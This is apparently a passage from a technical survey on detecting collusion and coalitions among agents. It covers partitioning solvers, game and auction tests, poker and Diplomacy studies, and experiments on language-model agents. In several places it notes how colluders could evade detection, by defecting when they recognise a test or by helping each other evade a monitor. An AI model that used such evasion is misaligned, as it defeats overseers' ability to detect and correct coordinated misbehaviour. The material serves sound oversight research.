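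Aref and Ng compared Troika with Gurobi, a commercial solver, on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Both had ten minutes per graph and could stop once the optimality gap was at most 5 per cent. On 26 data sets of objects described by their attributes, Troika found an optimal partition for 23 and averaged 23 seconds, while Gurobi found one for 18 and averaged 57 seconds.

| Data set | Objects | Nonzero pairs | Troika: value and time | Gurobi: value and time |
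|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 34 | 561 | 964 in 0.01 s | 964 in 0.07 s |
| Companies | 137 | 9,316 | 81,802 in 4.4 s | 78,548 in 5.0 s |
| Primary tumour | 339 | 54,949 | 323,614 in 178 s | 322,867 in 2.9 s |
| Lecturers | 797 | 306,915 | 14,306 in 249 s | 1,189 in 601 s |

The companies are the West German ones whose optimal partition Grötschel and Wakabayashi found uninteresting. The value of Gurobi's partition is 4 per cent below the optimum, which is within the tolerance. For the lecturers, Troika's value is within 1 per cent of the optimum, while Gurobi had not converged after four hours. Combo by itself reached 14,298 in 11 seconds, so most of Troika's time was again spent establishing the guarantee.

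The result for 797 lecturers does not show how many agents can be handled in general. Most of the 26 data sets were easy, because either the linear program's solution already consisted of 0s and 1s or its bound matched a partition that a heuristic had found. Aref and Ng say Troika usually handles up to 5,000 nonzero pairs, or about 100 agents if every pair has a weight. Some graphs with only 50 nodes were difficult, and on eight graphs with random weights Troika had no advantage over Gurobi.

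A polynomial-time method can be slower on graphs of this size. *Box-Cone Representations of Bound-Factor RLT Constraints in Semidefinite Relaxations* (2026) applied two semidefinite solvers to a data set of 33 cars, and both reached the one-hour limit, whereas Troika had solved it in 0.02 seconds.

Proving that a partition is optimal does not correct a poor choice of weights. Aref and Ng applied Troika to correlations between the stock returns of large American companies, keeping only the unusually high or low correlations. In the 2008 data, every remaining correlation was positive, so the optimal partition put all 294 stocks in one group. A shock that affects every agent could similarly make all the weights in an interaction record positive, and the optimal partition would then put every agent in one group.

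### Random, structured and sparse records

Sukegawa measured how much the pattern of weights affects Gurobi's solving time on graphs of 30 agents. The times below are for the reduced set of constraints, using ten graphs of each kind and an ordinary laptop.

| Weights | Range of times | Average |
|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 at random | 6.3 to 26.3 s | 11.6 s |
| +1, 0 or −1 at random | 1.0 to 8.6 s | 4.9 s |
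| Five planted groups of six, 25 per cent of signs wrong | 0.2 to 1.1 s | 0.6 s |

The solver was about twenty times faster on graphs with planted groups than on graphs with random signs, so a record without any real groups may take the longest to solve. A null-model test would also be slow, because solving a thousand simulated graphs as hard as the random ones would take more than three hours, even for 30 agents.

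Graphs with more missing links are usually faster to solve. In the tests by Belyi and colleagues, random graphs of 23 agents took an average of 18 seconds when few pairs had a weight of zero, 0.22 seconds when about 40 per cent did and 0.001 seconds when about 80 per cent did. Sparse graphs also tend to split into disconnected parts, which Troika solves one at a time. If an agent has only one link and that link is positive, the agent always belongs in the same group as its neighbour, so Troika merges the two before the search begins.

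However, the pattern of the missing links can matter more than their number. Belyi and colleagues also tested records that link machines to the parts they process, with no links between two machines or two parts. On one such graph with only 59 nodes, their method took 1,494 seconds and CPLEX took 156 seconds. A market record in which buyers deal only with sellers has the same form. Graphs of this form contain no triangles, so the shortest cycles that reveal a disagreement have four links.

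### Local moves and multilevel heuristics

Larger records require heuristics, which look for a good partition without proving how good it is. A simple heuristic, greedy additive edge contraction, starts with every agent alone and repeatedly merges the two groups with the largest positive total weight between them. In the six-agent example, it first merges A with B and then D with E. The total weight is then 2 − 1 = 1 between C and {A,B} and 1 − 1 = 0 between C and {D,E}, so C joins A and B. No positive totals remain, so the algorithm stops, and the result is the optimal partition.

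Other heuristics improve an existing partition by moving one agent at a time to whichever group raises the total most. These can stop before reaching the best partition. Suppose two pairs, {A,B} and {C,D}, each have an internal weight of +5, and each of the four links between the pairs has weight +1. Moving any one agent to the other pair gains 2 but loses 5, yet merging the two pairs would raise the total from 10 to 14.

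A multilevel heuristic avoids this trap by contracting each group into a single node and adding up the weights between groups. The two pairs become two nodes with a weight of +4 between them, and a single move can join them. The heuristic repeats the contraction until no merger improves the partition. It then expands the nodes one level at a time, making local moves at each level to correct earlier mistakes.

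*A Distributed Multilevel Memetic Algorithm for Signed Graph Clustering* (Hausberger, Faraj and Schulz, 2022) adds an evolutionary search to this method. The search keeps a collection of partitions and combines them in pairs. To combine two partitions, it first merges only the agents that both partitions place together, then looks for improvements from there.

The method ran for an hour on 16 processor cores, using eleven real signed networks from sources such as Slashdot, Epinions and Wikipedia. The largest network by nodes had 138,592 nodes and 712,337 links, and the largest by links had 118,100 nodes and 1,461,058 links. The measure was the total weight of the links between groups, where lower is better. The method beat greedy contraction on every network, by 2.2 per cent overall. The improvement ranged from 0.03 per cent on a Wikipedia network to about 11 per cent on a chess network.

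These figures compare one heuristic with another, not with the optimum. Hausberger and colleagues report only one lower bound, which a partition could reach only if it had no disagreements. Their closest result is 8.35 per cent from that bound, and the gap could come from unavoidable disagreements, an imperfect search, or both.

The networks are also very sparse. In the one with the most nodes, each node has about ten links on average, and only 0.007 per cent of all possible pairs are linked. A fully observed record of 1,200 agents has 719,400 pairs, which is close to the number of links in that network, so a similar heuristic should be able to process it. However, these tests do not show how good the heuristic's partition would be on a dense graph.

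### Scale by method

| Method | Tested size and time | Guarantee | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEFAR, general games | 22 agents in at most 8 s | Optimal | Server, 256 GB |
| SMART's dynamic programming, general games | 27 agents in 57 min | Optimal | Server, 256 GB |
| Gurobi with Sukegawa's constraints, dense random signs | 30 agents in 6 to 26 s | Optimal | Laptop, 16 GB |
| Overlapping cycles, dense similarity networks | 158 agents in under 1 s | Optimal | Laptop, 16 GB |
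| Troika, dense similarity networks | 797 agents in 249 s | Within a stated gap | Laptop, 16 GB |
| Multilevel evolutionary heuristic, sparse networks | 138,592 agents in 1 hour | None | 16 cores, 100 GB |

An analyst with a dense record of 100 agents has a reasonable chance of proving a partition optimal or nearly optimal. With several hundred agents, a proof is realistic only if the groups are clear. With 1,200 agents, the analyst will probably need a heuristic.

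### Why nearly optimal partitions can name different agents

Like an approximation guarantee, a small optimality gap limits how much value is lost but not how many agents are misplaced. If the optimal partition is worth 1,000, a 5 per cent gap allows a shortfall of 50. With one sign per pair and a sign error rate of 0.2, a typical coalition of ten contributes 27, so the solver could miss it entirely and still be within the gap.

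A partition that is proven optimal may not be the only optimal one. If P and Q have weight +1, Q and R have +1, and P and R have −1, then the partitions {P,Q}, {R} and {P}, {Q,R} and {P,Q,R} all have a score of 1. Ten such triples, with negative weights between them, have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 optimal partitions. A solver normally returns one of them, and which one may depend only on the order of the agents in the file.

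*Multiplicity and Diversity* (2020) notes that listing every optimal solution takes a lot of computation, and describes Appa's alternative of starting from one optimal solution and looking for another that is as different as possible. In the integer program, the analyst can require the objective value to stay within a chosen distance of the optimum, then maximise the number of pairs of agents that switch between sharing a group and being in different groups. If the most different partition still contains the suspected group, that group does not depend on which solution the solver returns.

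The chosen distance from the optimum should be an amount of evidence, not a percentage. When the weights are log ratios, a partition worth 3 less than the optimum makes the observed record about 20 times (e³) less probable, whatever the number of agents. A 5 per cent tolerance allows a shortfall of 0.3 when the optimum is worth 6, but 50 when it is worth 1,000.

### Reporting pairs that stay together

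The analyst can test how strongly the record supports grouping two agents by forcing them into different groups and solving again. In the six-agent example, separating A from B lowers the best value from 6 to 4, while separating A from C lowers it only to 5. With log-ratio weights, this means the record is 7.4 times less probable under the best partition that separates A from B than under the optimal partition, but only 2.7 times less probable under the best one that separates A from C. Checking every pair in a suspected group of ten takes 45 extra solver runs.

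A second check is to compare all the partitions close to the optimum. Three partitions in the example have a value of at least 5. A and B are together in all three, as are D and E, but A and C are together in only one. The analyst could therefore report the pairs A and B, and D and E, and list C as uncertain. For larger records, the analyst can collect partitions by running a heuristic with different random seeds. The share of runs that put two agents together is not a probability, though, because the heuristic may find some good partitions much more often than others.

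Resampling measures how much the groups depend on a few unusual observations, which these checks do not measure because they keep the data fixed. From a record of 100 ballots, the analyst draws 100 at random with replacement, recalculates all the weights and solves again. After 200 repetitions, the analyst can report the share of resamples in which each pair of agents are in the same group. If each run takes five seconds, all 200 take about 17 minutes.

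Each draw should take a whole ballot, auction or day, with all the agents' actions in it. Drawing separately for each pair would treat one fault that affected many pairs as many independent errors. If events close together in time depend on one another, the analyst should draw longer blocks. Resampling is not possible when the record has only one observation per pair.

A pair that stays together in nearly every resample may still be innocent. For example, two honest copies of the same model will probably stay together because they really are similar. A group that formed by chance can also look stable, because every resample reuses the observations that produced it. The group therefore still has to pass the test against a null model.

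## Experiments that infer coalitions from play in games

A detector's weights depend on how often each signal occurs inside and outside coalitions, and an analyst can measure those rates only when the coalitions are already known. Games provide such cases because researchers can plant coalitions in them. An overseer can gather evidence actively, by designing games in which colluding and non-colluding agents should behave differently, or passively, by scoring play that would have happened anyway.

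### A Prisoner's Dilemma for each pair

Xu and colleagues use active tests. They assume that the members of a coalition secretly pool their rewards and act as a single player to maximize the total. Their basic test is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which agents X and Y each choose to cooperate or defect. Each cell below gives X's payoff and then Y's.

| | Y cooperates | Y defects |
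|---|---|---|
| X cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| X defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If X and Y are separate, each earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each. If they pool their rewards, they care only about the sum, which is 6 when both cooperate, 5 when one does and 2 when neither does, so both cooperate. The overseer proposes that both agents defect and observes whether either departs from this. If the assumptions hold, the test always correctly shows whether X and Y pool their rewards, and the overseer can record a weight of +1 for a departure and −1 for none.

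### Iterative Grouping

Testing every pair among fifty agents in its own game takes 1,225 games. Xu and colleagues need far fewer because they combine tests, much as a laboratory tests pooled blood samples before testing individual patients. In a combined game, each agent plays several dilemmas at once and receives the sum of the payoffs. Because the dilemmas don't affect each other's payoffs, some agent departs from the proposal exactly when at least one of the tested pairs colludes.

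The Iterative Grouping algorithm uses these combined games to search for each agent's partners. Suppose six agents have the true partition {1,2,4}, {3,6}, {5}.

1. Agent 1 plays the dilemma with all five others. Somebody departs, so agent 1 has a partner.
2. The overseer splits the five into {2,3} and {4,5,6}, and tests agent 1 against {2,3}. Somebody departs again, so there is a partner in that half.
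3. A test against agent 2 alone also produces a departure, and the algorithm merges agents 1 and 2.
4. Agent 1 then plays with 3, 4, 5 and 6, and somebody departs. Two more games, against {3,4} and then against 3 alone, lead to agent 4.
5. A game with 3, 5 and 6 produces no departure, so the coalition {1,2,4} is complete.

Each halving takes one game, so finding a partner among 49 others takes at most six games after the one that reveals a partner exists. Xu and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs at most n log₂ n + 3n games for n agents, or about 432 for 50 agents. The total is much lower when collusion is rare. If none of the 50 agents collude, the algorithm stops after 50 games, and if the only coalition has ten members, it needs at most 113.

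A method that gets one yes-or-no answer per game needs at least 158 games in the worst case, because 157 answers cannot distinguish all the partitions of 50 agents. This limit does not apply if the overseer can see the result for each pair. In that case, 25 pairs can play at the same time, and a tournament schedule covers all 1,225 pairs in 49 rounds.

### Tests inside an auction

Few overseers can make agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma, so Xu and colleagues also build their test into an auction. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid or a personal reserve price, whichever is larger. The overseer knows what the item is worth to each agent and sets the reserve prices.

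Suppose the item is worth 10 to agent 1 and at most 7 to anyone else. The overseer sets a reserve price of 7 for the agents it wants to test as possible partners and 10 for everyone else, including agent 1. If agent 1 bids honestly, it pays 10 for an item worth 10 and gains nothing. If one of the tested agents is a partner, agent 1 can bid 7 and let the partner bid 10. The partner then wins, pays 7 and gives the item to agent 1, so the coalition gains 3. Dishonest bidding is therefore profitable only if agent 1 has a partner in the tested set.

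The overseer cannot choose which agent will value the next item most, so the algorithm keeps a separate search for every known group and advances whichever search the item allows. Xu and colleagues simulated this with up to 1,000 agents and ran each setting 100 times. With 1,000 agents and a random number of coalitions, half of the runs found the correct partition within 16,055 auctions and 99 per cent within 19,510. The simulated agents always responded as the theory predicts, so the experiments do not test how well the method works when agents make mistakes.

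### Observing which agents depart

An auctioneer can usually see which bidder behaved oddly, not just that someone did. *Deviate or Not* (Xu, Feng and Fang, 2025) extends the method to an overseer who learns which agents departed from the proposal. It uses a one-sided dilemma in which agent j can give up 1 so that agent i receives 2. Agent j refuses if it is not in a coalition with i, but accepts if it is, because the coalition gains 1 overall.

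All the agents can now search at the same time. Suppose there are four agents with the true partition {1,4}, {2,3}. In the first round, each agent gets the chance to help every agent with a lower number. Agent 2 refuses to help agent 1, but agents 3 and 4 both depart from the proposal, so each has a partner with a lower number. In the second round, agents 3 and 4 each get the chance to help only agent 1. Only agent 4 does, so it belongs with agent 1, and agent 3 belongs with agent 2. The same procedure takes at most seven rounds for 50 agents and at most twelve for 1,200. An overseer who can log each choice separately needs only one round, because agent 4's choices towards agents 1, 2 and 3 reveal its partner.

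These figures assume that an agent can face all the others at once. If each agent can interact with at most ten others per round, 50 agents need at least five rounds, and the paper's algorithm takes at most 17.

*Deviate or Not* also contains an auction that counts the coalitions in a single round. The item is worth 1 to everyone, there is no reserve price, and the overseer proposes that everybody bid zero. A coalition needs only one raised bid to win the item for nothing, so exactly one member of each coalition raises its bid. Fifty agents acting separately would produce 50 raised bids, but if ten of them formed a coalition, there would be 41. However, an honest agent that forgets to bid looks the same as a coalition member that deliberately doesn't raise its bid. The paper proves its results and includes no experiments.

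### When agents make mistakes or cooperate anyway

Both algorithms recover the whole partition, but only if every answer is free of errors. Iterative Grouping is especially fragile because it never rechecks a result. If all 50 agents are separate and each has a 1 per cent chance of cooperating by mistake in any dilemma, the first game contains 49 dilemmas and 98 choices, so the chance that at least one agent cooperates is 63 per cent. The algorithm then searches for a partner for agent 1, although none exists. Even if nobody makes another mistake, it keeps moving to the untested half until one agent is left, and merges that agent with agent 1.

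A single wrong answer can also make Iterative Grouping merge two real coalitions. If each coalition has five members, there are 25 pairs between them. In a weighted graph game with weights of ±1, one false link would be outweighed by the other 24 pairs, and the coalitions would stay apart. When agents are unreliable, testing the pairs separately, repeating the tests and partitioning the resulting weights is therefore safer.

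Language models that aren't in a coalition don't reliably defect. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5 per cent for a small OpenAI model to 71.5 per cent for an Anthropic one, compared with about 37 per cent for people in one-shot games. The model's provider explained more of the variation than its size or reasoning ability. By contrast, all the modern models in *CoopEval* (2026) defected throughout in ordinary social dilemmas. The two results are hard to reconcile without knowing how much the prompts and payoffs matter, so an overseer would have to measure the cooperation rate for the models and instructions in use.

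The weights are log ratios, and the rate has a large effect on them. The table assumes that both members of a colluding pair cooperate in 90 per cent of tests and that separate agents choose independently.

| Cooperation rate of separate agents | How often both cooperate | Weight if both cooperate | Weight otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (lowest model) | 0.02% | +8.3 | −2.3 |
| 37% (people) | 14% | +1.9 | −2.2 |
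| 71.5% (highest model) | 51% | +0.6 | −1.6 |

Mutual cooperation is strong evidence of collusion if the agents normally defect, but almost no evidence if they cooperate with everyone. Counting it as +1 in both cases would put many groups of models that simply cooperate with everyone in the partition.

Copies of one model may not choose independently either. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that information about how similar two agents are can lead them to cooperate, although models differ greatly in how they respond to it. When models judged for themselves how similar another model's reasoning was to their own, they systematically rated it as highly similar. Two agents could therefore cooperate without any arrangement, because each expects the other to think as it does.

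The test can also miss real coalitions. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of one model did well in games where they had to choose the same action, but tended to duplicate each other's choice when the best outcome required different ones. The auction test requires different actions, because one partner has to bid low and the other high. A coalition of copies that cannot communicate might fail to coordinate their bids and be classified as separate agents. Some coalitions may also have no reason to pool rewards. For example, two agents that help each other evade a monitor may still defect against each other for points in an unrelated game.

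Colluders who recognise the test can evade it by defecting. In the basic dilemma they lose 4 points by doing so, which matters little if their collusion earns much more elsewhere. Xu and colleagues leave strategic manipulation and imperfectly rational agents to future work, and *Deviate or Not* adds noisy observations and coalitions that change over time.

### Scoring who helps whom in poker

An analyst who only observes gives colluders no test to recognise, but has to find their influence in ordinary play. *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) does this for poker, where two players can collude without showing each other their cards. For example, one can raise whenever the other does, which makes it expensive for a third player to stay in the hand.

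Their method needs a value function, which estimates how much each player can expect to win from any point in a hand. The method records how each player's action changes everyone's expected winnings, then adds up these changes over the hand. It attributes changes due to the cards to chance rather than to any player. In the paper's example, the players' actions have the following effects.

| | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on C |
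|---|---|---|---|
| A's actions | −3 | +8 | −5 |
| B's actions | +13 | −6 | −7 |

The total impact score for A and B is the sum of their effects on themselves and each other: −3 + 8 + 13 − 6 = 12. The marginal impact score measures how much better each treated the other than it treated C. A's actions gave B 8 and C −5, a difference of 13. B's actions gave A 13 and C −7, a difference of 20. The score is the sum of these differences, 33.

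Mazrooei and colleagues tested the scores on 14 computer players, a strong and a weak version of each of seven types. The strong and weak sets each included one colluding pair, whose members valued each other's winnings at 90 per cent of their own. Other players were honest, played defensively, or always helped the player on their left or right. Those last players imitated poor players whose mistakes happen to benefit a neighbour. Every group of three played a million hands of a shortened form of Texas hold'em with two betting rounds. Among the 91 possible pairs, the two colluding pairs ranked as follows.

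| Strategy behind the value function | Ranks by total impact | Ranks by marginal impact |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 |
| Weaker | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 |

The weak colluders lost money overall, so a search for unusually successful players would have missed them. But accidental helpers also ranked near the top. With the stronger value function, two players who always helped the neighbour on their right had a marginal impact score of 119.6, higher than the strong colluders' 109.2. The scores measure who benefits from an action, and poor play can benefit another player as much as deliberate collusion does.

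Mazrooei and colleagues rank pairs for a human investigator and do not partition the players. Their scores are already signed, though, so we can partition the players to see where the accidental helpers would end up. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a score is about ±15, so 15 is a reasonable baseline to subtract from each score. With the total impact scores from the stronger value function, only four pairs keep a positive weight. The optimal partition then has each colluding pair as its own group, three accidental helpers in another group, and the other seven players on their own.

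| Group | Scores between members | Value after subtracting 15 per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Strong colluders | 100.6 | 85.6 |
| Weak colluders | 38.6 | 23.6 |
| Three accidental helpers | 37.5, 34.9 and 8.0 | 35.4 |

The partition finds every colluder, but it also returns a false group with a higher value than one of the real coalitions. One accidental helper appears in four of the ten highest-scoring pairs because it helps anyone in the right seat. These errors are not independent, and more hands of poker would only make the false group look more certain. An analyst could instead compare how a player treats one partner with how it treats others when they sit in the same seat.

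Both colluding pairs stayed among the top four with only a tenth of the hands. Mazrooei and colleagues note that professional online players often play more than 400,000 hands a year. But even in this smaller test, each pair played about 1.2 million hands together, 100,000 with each of the twelve other players.

The method also needs known rules and a good estimate of every player's prospects, which an overseer will rarely have for agents that write code or exchange messages. Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, avoid these requirements by measuring the mutual information between players' actions. They report that this measure detects different degrees of collusion in repeated Rock Paper Scissors and also works in poker. The scores again need a baseline before they can serve as signed weights. They also do not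 show who benefits, so two rivals who react closely to each other's moves can score high.

### Agreements in Diplomacy

Neither poker score uses what the players say to each other. *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions* (Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, then all move their units at the same time. Alliances are part of the game, so the study concerns coalitions, not collusion. The players were people on the website webDiplomacy.

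The method looks for agreements about particular units, such as Italy telling Austria that an Italian fleet will move to the Eastern Mediterranean. The language model GPT-4o first lists the places that two players mention. A second model, from Meta's Diplomacy-playing system CICERO, predicts each unit's move with and without the conversation. A move that becomes much more likely with the conversation suggests an agreement. After a filter removes units whose possible destinations never came up, a classifier combines the predictions for the remaining units.

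Kulkarni and colleagues labelled five games by hand. The games contained 16,962 cases, each pairing one unit with one conversation between two players, and 444 of them involved an agreement. They trained the classifier on 80 per cent of the labelled data and tested it on the rest.

| Method | Share of reported agreements that were real | Share of real agreements found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 26% | 47% |
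| Classifier on CICERO's predictions alone | 43% | 45% |
| Combined method | 63% | 48% |

Combining the two models removed many false reports but found hardly any additional agreements. The test data would have contained only about 90 real agreements, so the 48 per cent could easily be off by ten percentage points.

Players also break agreements, so a second stage estimates which ones they will keep. It multiplies an agreement's strategic value to each player by that player's estimate of the chance that the other will comply, then multiplies the two players' scores. To test the score, Kulkarni and colleagues ranked each agreement against alternative orders for the same units. Among 7,434 agreements labelled by their classifier, the score ranked the agreed orders first for 74 per cent of kept agreements and 26 per cent of broken ones. CICERO's estimate of strategic value, used alone, ranked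 kept and broken agreements about equally. In the hand-labelled games, the score ranked the agreed orders first for 94 per cent of kept agreements and 0 per cent of broken ones. The larger test is partly circular, because CICERO's predictions of the players' moves helped to produce both the labels and the scores.

An analyst can roughly convert the error rates into weights. If the test figures hold for all five labelled games, the combined method reports an agreement in 48 per cent of cases that have one and 0.8 per cent of cases that do not. A report then has a log ratio of about +4.1, and the absence of a report has −0.6. Each weight is evidence about only one unit, so adding them up does not measure whether two players are allied. A conversation covers about eleven units on average, and one unit with a reported agreement and ten units without one would sum to about −2.3, as if making an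 agreement were evidence against an alliance. The analyst would need to know how many agreements allied and unallied players typically make, which requires games with labelled alliances.

Kulkarni and colleagues produce a graph in which two players can have several agreements with each other, and one player can have agreements with several others at once. They deliberately avoid a partition, which would lose these overlaps. The choice of period also matters, since two players may cooperate for ten turns and fight for the next ten. Adding up their weights over the whole game could give a total near zero. Partitioning each turn separately would show the change, but with much less evidence for each group.

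## Experiments that separate collusion from similarity among language-model agents

Deployed agents are often copies of one language model, and copies can make the same choices without any contact. Berg and colleagues tested whether a detector can tell such agents from agents working together. They looked for groups in the agents' hidden states, which are the numbers a neural network computes internally while choosing an action.

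### Splitting a graph of hidden states

For each pair of agents, Berg and colleagues estimate the mutual information between the two hidden states over many samples. These weights are never negative, so their method does not look for the highest-value partition. It divides the agents into two sides, A and B, and tries to minimise the normalised cut:

Ncut(A,B) = cut(A,B)/vol(A) + cut(A,B)/vol(B).

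Here cut(A,B) is the total weight of the pairs with one agent on each side. The volume vol(A) is the sum, over every agent in A, of the weights of all the pairs that agent belongs to. Dividing by the volumes discourages splits that cut off only one weakly connected agent.

Suppose that PQ and RS have weight 3 and the other four pairs among P, Q, R and S have weight 1. Separating {P,Q} from {R,S} cuts a weight of 4, and each side has a volume of 10, so the normalised cut is 0.8. Separating P from the other three cuts a weight of 5 and gives 5/5 + 5/15 = 1.33, which is worse. Subtracting a baseline of 2 from every weight and then finding the optimal partition also gives {P,Q} and {R,S}.

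Minimising the normalised cut exactly is computationally hard, so the method approximates it. It calculates the Fiedler vector, an eigenvector of a matrix built from the weights, which gives each agent a number. Agents with negative numbers go on one side and the rest on the other. The analyst can then split each side again to look for smaller groups.

The optimal partition of a signed graph can put every agent in its own group, but this method always splits the agents into two sides. If all six weights in the example were equal, every split would have a normalised cut of 1.33, so the choice between them would be arbitrary. Berg and colleagues therefore also calculate the ratio of the average weight within the two sides to the average weight between them. This ratio is 3 in the example and would be 1 if all the weights were equal.

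### Planted groups and shared inputs

The main experiment used twelve small neural networks in three groups of four, each containing two pairs. The agents learned by trial and error to choose the same action as the rest of their group, and earned a bonus for matching their partner. After 20,000 rounds of training, the first split kept every group whole in four of the five runs and misplaced one agent in the other. Further splits recovered all six pairs in every run. In a longer experiment, two agents swapped groups partway through. The average reward soon returned to its earlier level, but the splits matched the new groups in all five runs.

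These results show that the method recovered which agents had received the same information, but they do not show that the agents influenced one another. In each round, members of a group received the same group target as part of their input, and partners also received the same pair target. The networks had no memory and exchanged no messages, so each hidden state depended only on the network's weights and current input. If the weights stayed fixed during measurement, only the shared targets could make two agents' hidden states vary together.

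Berg and colleagues also ran a control in which agents behaved alike without any contact. They divided twelve agents into three groups, gave each group a fixed rule for turning an input into one of four actions, and trained each agent separately to follow its group's rule. Given the same inputs, members of a group chose the same action 98.4 per cent of the time. Two standard clustering methods applied to these actions recovered the three groups perfectly, with an adjusted Rand index of 1.00. This index measures the agreement between two partitions, and is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance.

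The optimal partition of a signed graph would produce the same false alarm. If the baseline were above the level of agreement between groups and below the level within them, all 18 pairs within groups would have positive weights and all other pairs would have negative ones.

For the hidden states, Berg and colleagues gave every agent its own random inputs. The average weight within the two sides was then only 1 per cent higher than that between them, and the adjusted Rand index was 0.22. If that score comes from a single split, the maximum possible was 0.52, because two sides cannot separate three groups. When they gave all the agents the same inputs, the false groups reappeared in the hidden states.

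The two measurements used different inputs, so the comparison does not show that hidden states are better evidence than behaviour. When separately trained networks receive independent inputs, their hidden states and actions are both independent, so clustering the actions would have found no real groups either. The independent inputs removed the false alarm, but an overseer can seldom arrange such inputs for deployed agents that work in the same market or codebase.

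Berg and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with about 600 million parameters, but no agents interacted in this test. They gave the model prompts about Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, and treated its hidden state at each name as an agent. When the prompts described two teams, the split recovered them in all five runs, although mutual information was only about 9 per cent higher within teams than between them. When a prompt put Alice and Bob on one team but described Alice working closely with Carol, the split followed the stated teams every time. The test shows how one small model represents a description of teams, and that official team labels can hide working relationships in the same description.

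### Models that make the same mistakes

Two agents that both give the right answer provide little evidence of contact, since competence explains the match. Matching wrong answers look more suspicious, but language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices. In a second set of 71 models, the figures were 60 and 33 per cent.

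In the larger set, sharing a developer raised the rate by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after allowing for these factors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

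Later studies also found correlated errors in other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters.

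Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models err together. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both are wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

One study tested 15 models on whether claims were true, reading the models' judgements from their hidden states. With one kind of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models in different families.

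These correlations can make honest pairs look like colluders. Suppose that two honest agents each make a certain mistake in 10 per cent of tasks. If their errors are independent, both make it in 1 per cent of tasks, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both make it in 4.2 per cent. The table shows the sum of log ratios over 1,000 tasks, assuming that colluding pairs share the mistake in 5 per cent of them.

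| Pair | Shared mistakes | Weight if the honest rate is set at 1% | Weight if it is set at 4.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, independent errors | 10 | −24.7 | −6.2 |
| Honest, correlation of 0.36 | 42 | +28.1 | −0.7 |
| Colluding | 50 | +41.3 | +0.7 |

An analyst who assumes independent errors would give the honest but similar pair a strongly positive weight. Using the higher baseline corrects this, but it also leaves almost no evidence about the colluding pair. More tasks would help only slowly because the two rates are close.

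Shared mistakes also violate the assumption that errors in different pairs are independent, because one misleading question can produce the same wrong answer in every copy of a model. If the agents run on three models, the optimal partition might simply group them by model.

Using different models reduces this problem but does not remove it. In the example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate of shared mistakes from 4.2 to 3.3 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families barely changed how often both accepted a false claim. The rate fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one kind of classifier and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another.

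Prompts can also create patterns across agents. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* describes a guessing game in which agents received minimal feedback about the group and could not communicate directly. Giving each agent a persona produced stable differences between them. When the prompt also told them to think about what the others might do, their contributions began to complement one another in pursuing the shared goal. A baseline measured with one set of prompts may therefore be wrong for another, even if the models are the same and the agents never exchange a message.

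### Adding a private channel

A more direct way to separate contact from similarity is to keep the models, prompts and tasks the same and change only which agents can communicate. Nakamura and colleagues did this in Colosseum, using cooperative tasks such as dividing software tickets. The tasks have known rewards, so the researchers can calculate each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the coalition. If two coalition members have regrets of 1 and 3 and the others average 5, the coalition advantage is 5 − 2 = 3.

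For each of nineteen models, Nakamura and colleagues ran ten versions of the task with only a public channel. They then repeated them with a private channel between two randomly chosen agents. The instructions described the channel neutrally and did not suggest collusion. Another language model rated the messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Effect of adding the private channel | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
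|---|---|---|
| Rating of the messages | +0.51 | +0.35 to +0.71 |
| Coalition advantage | +0.31 | −0.52 to +1.19 |

The messages looked more collusive, but the experiment did not show that the two agents gained anything. Coalition advantage rose for eleven of the nineteen models. If the channel had no effect and each model was equally likely to go up or down, at least eleven would rise about a third of the time. The higher rating is also hard to interpret, because one of the three sets of rating instructions lists secrecy as a sign of strong collusion, and a private channel may look secretive. Nakamura and colleagues add that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of an extra channel.

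Instructions had a larger effect. When the prompt told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, coalition advantage rose for fifteen models. The message rating rose by at least one point for fifteen models with that instruction and for only two without it.

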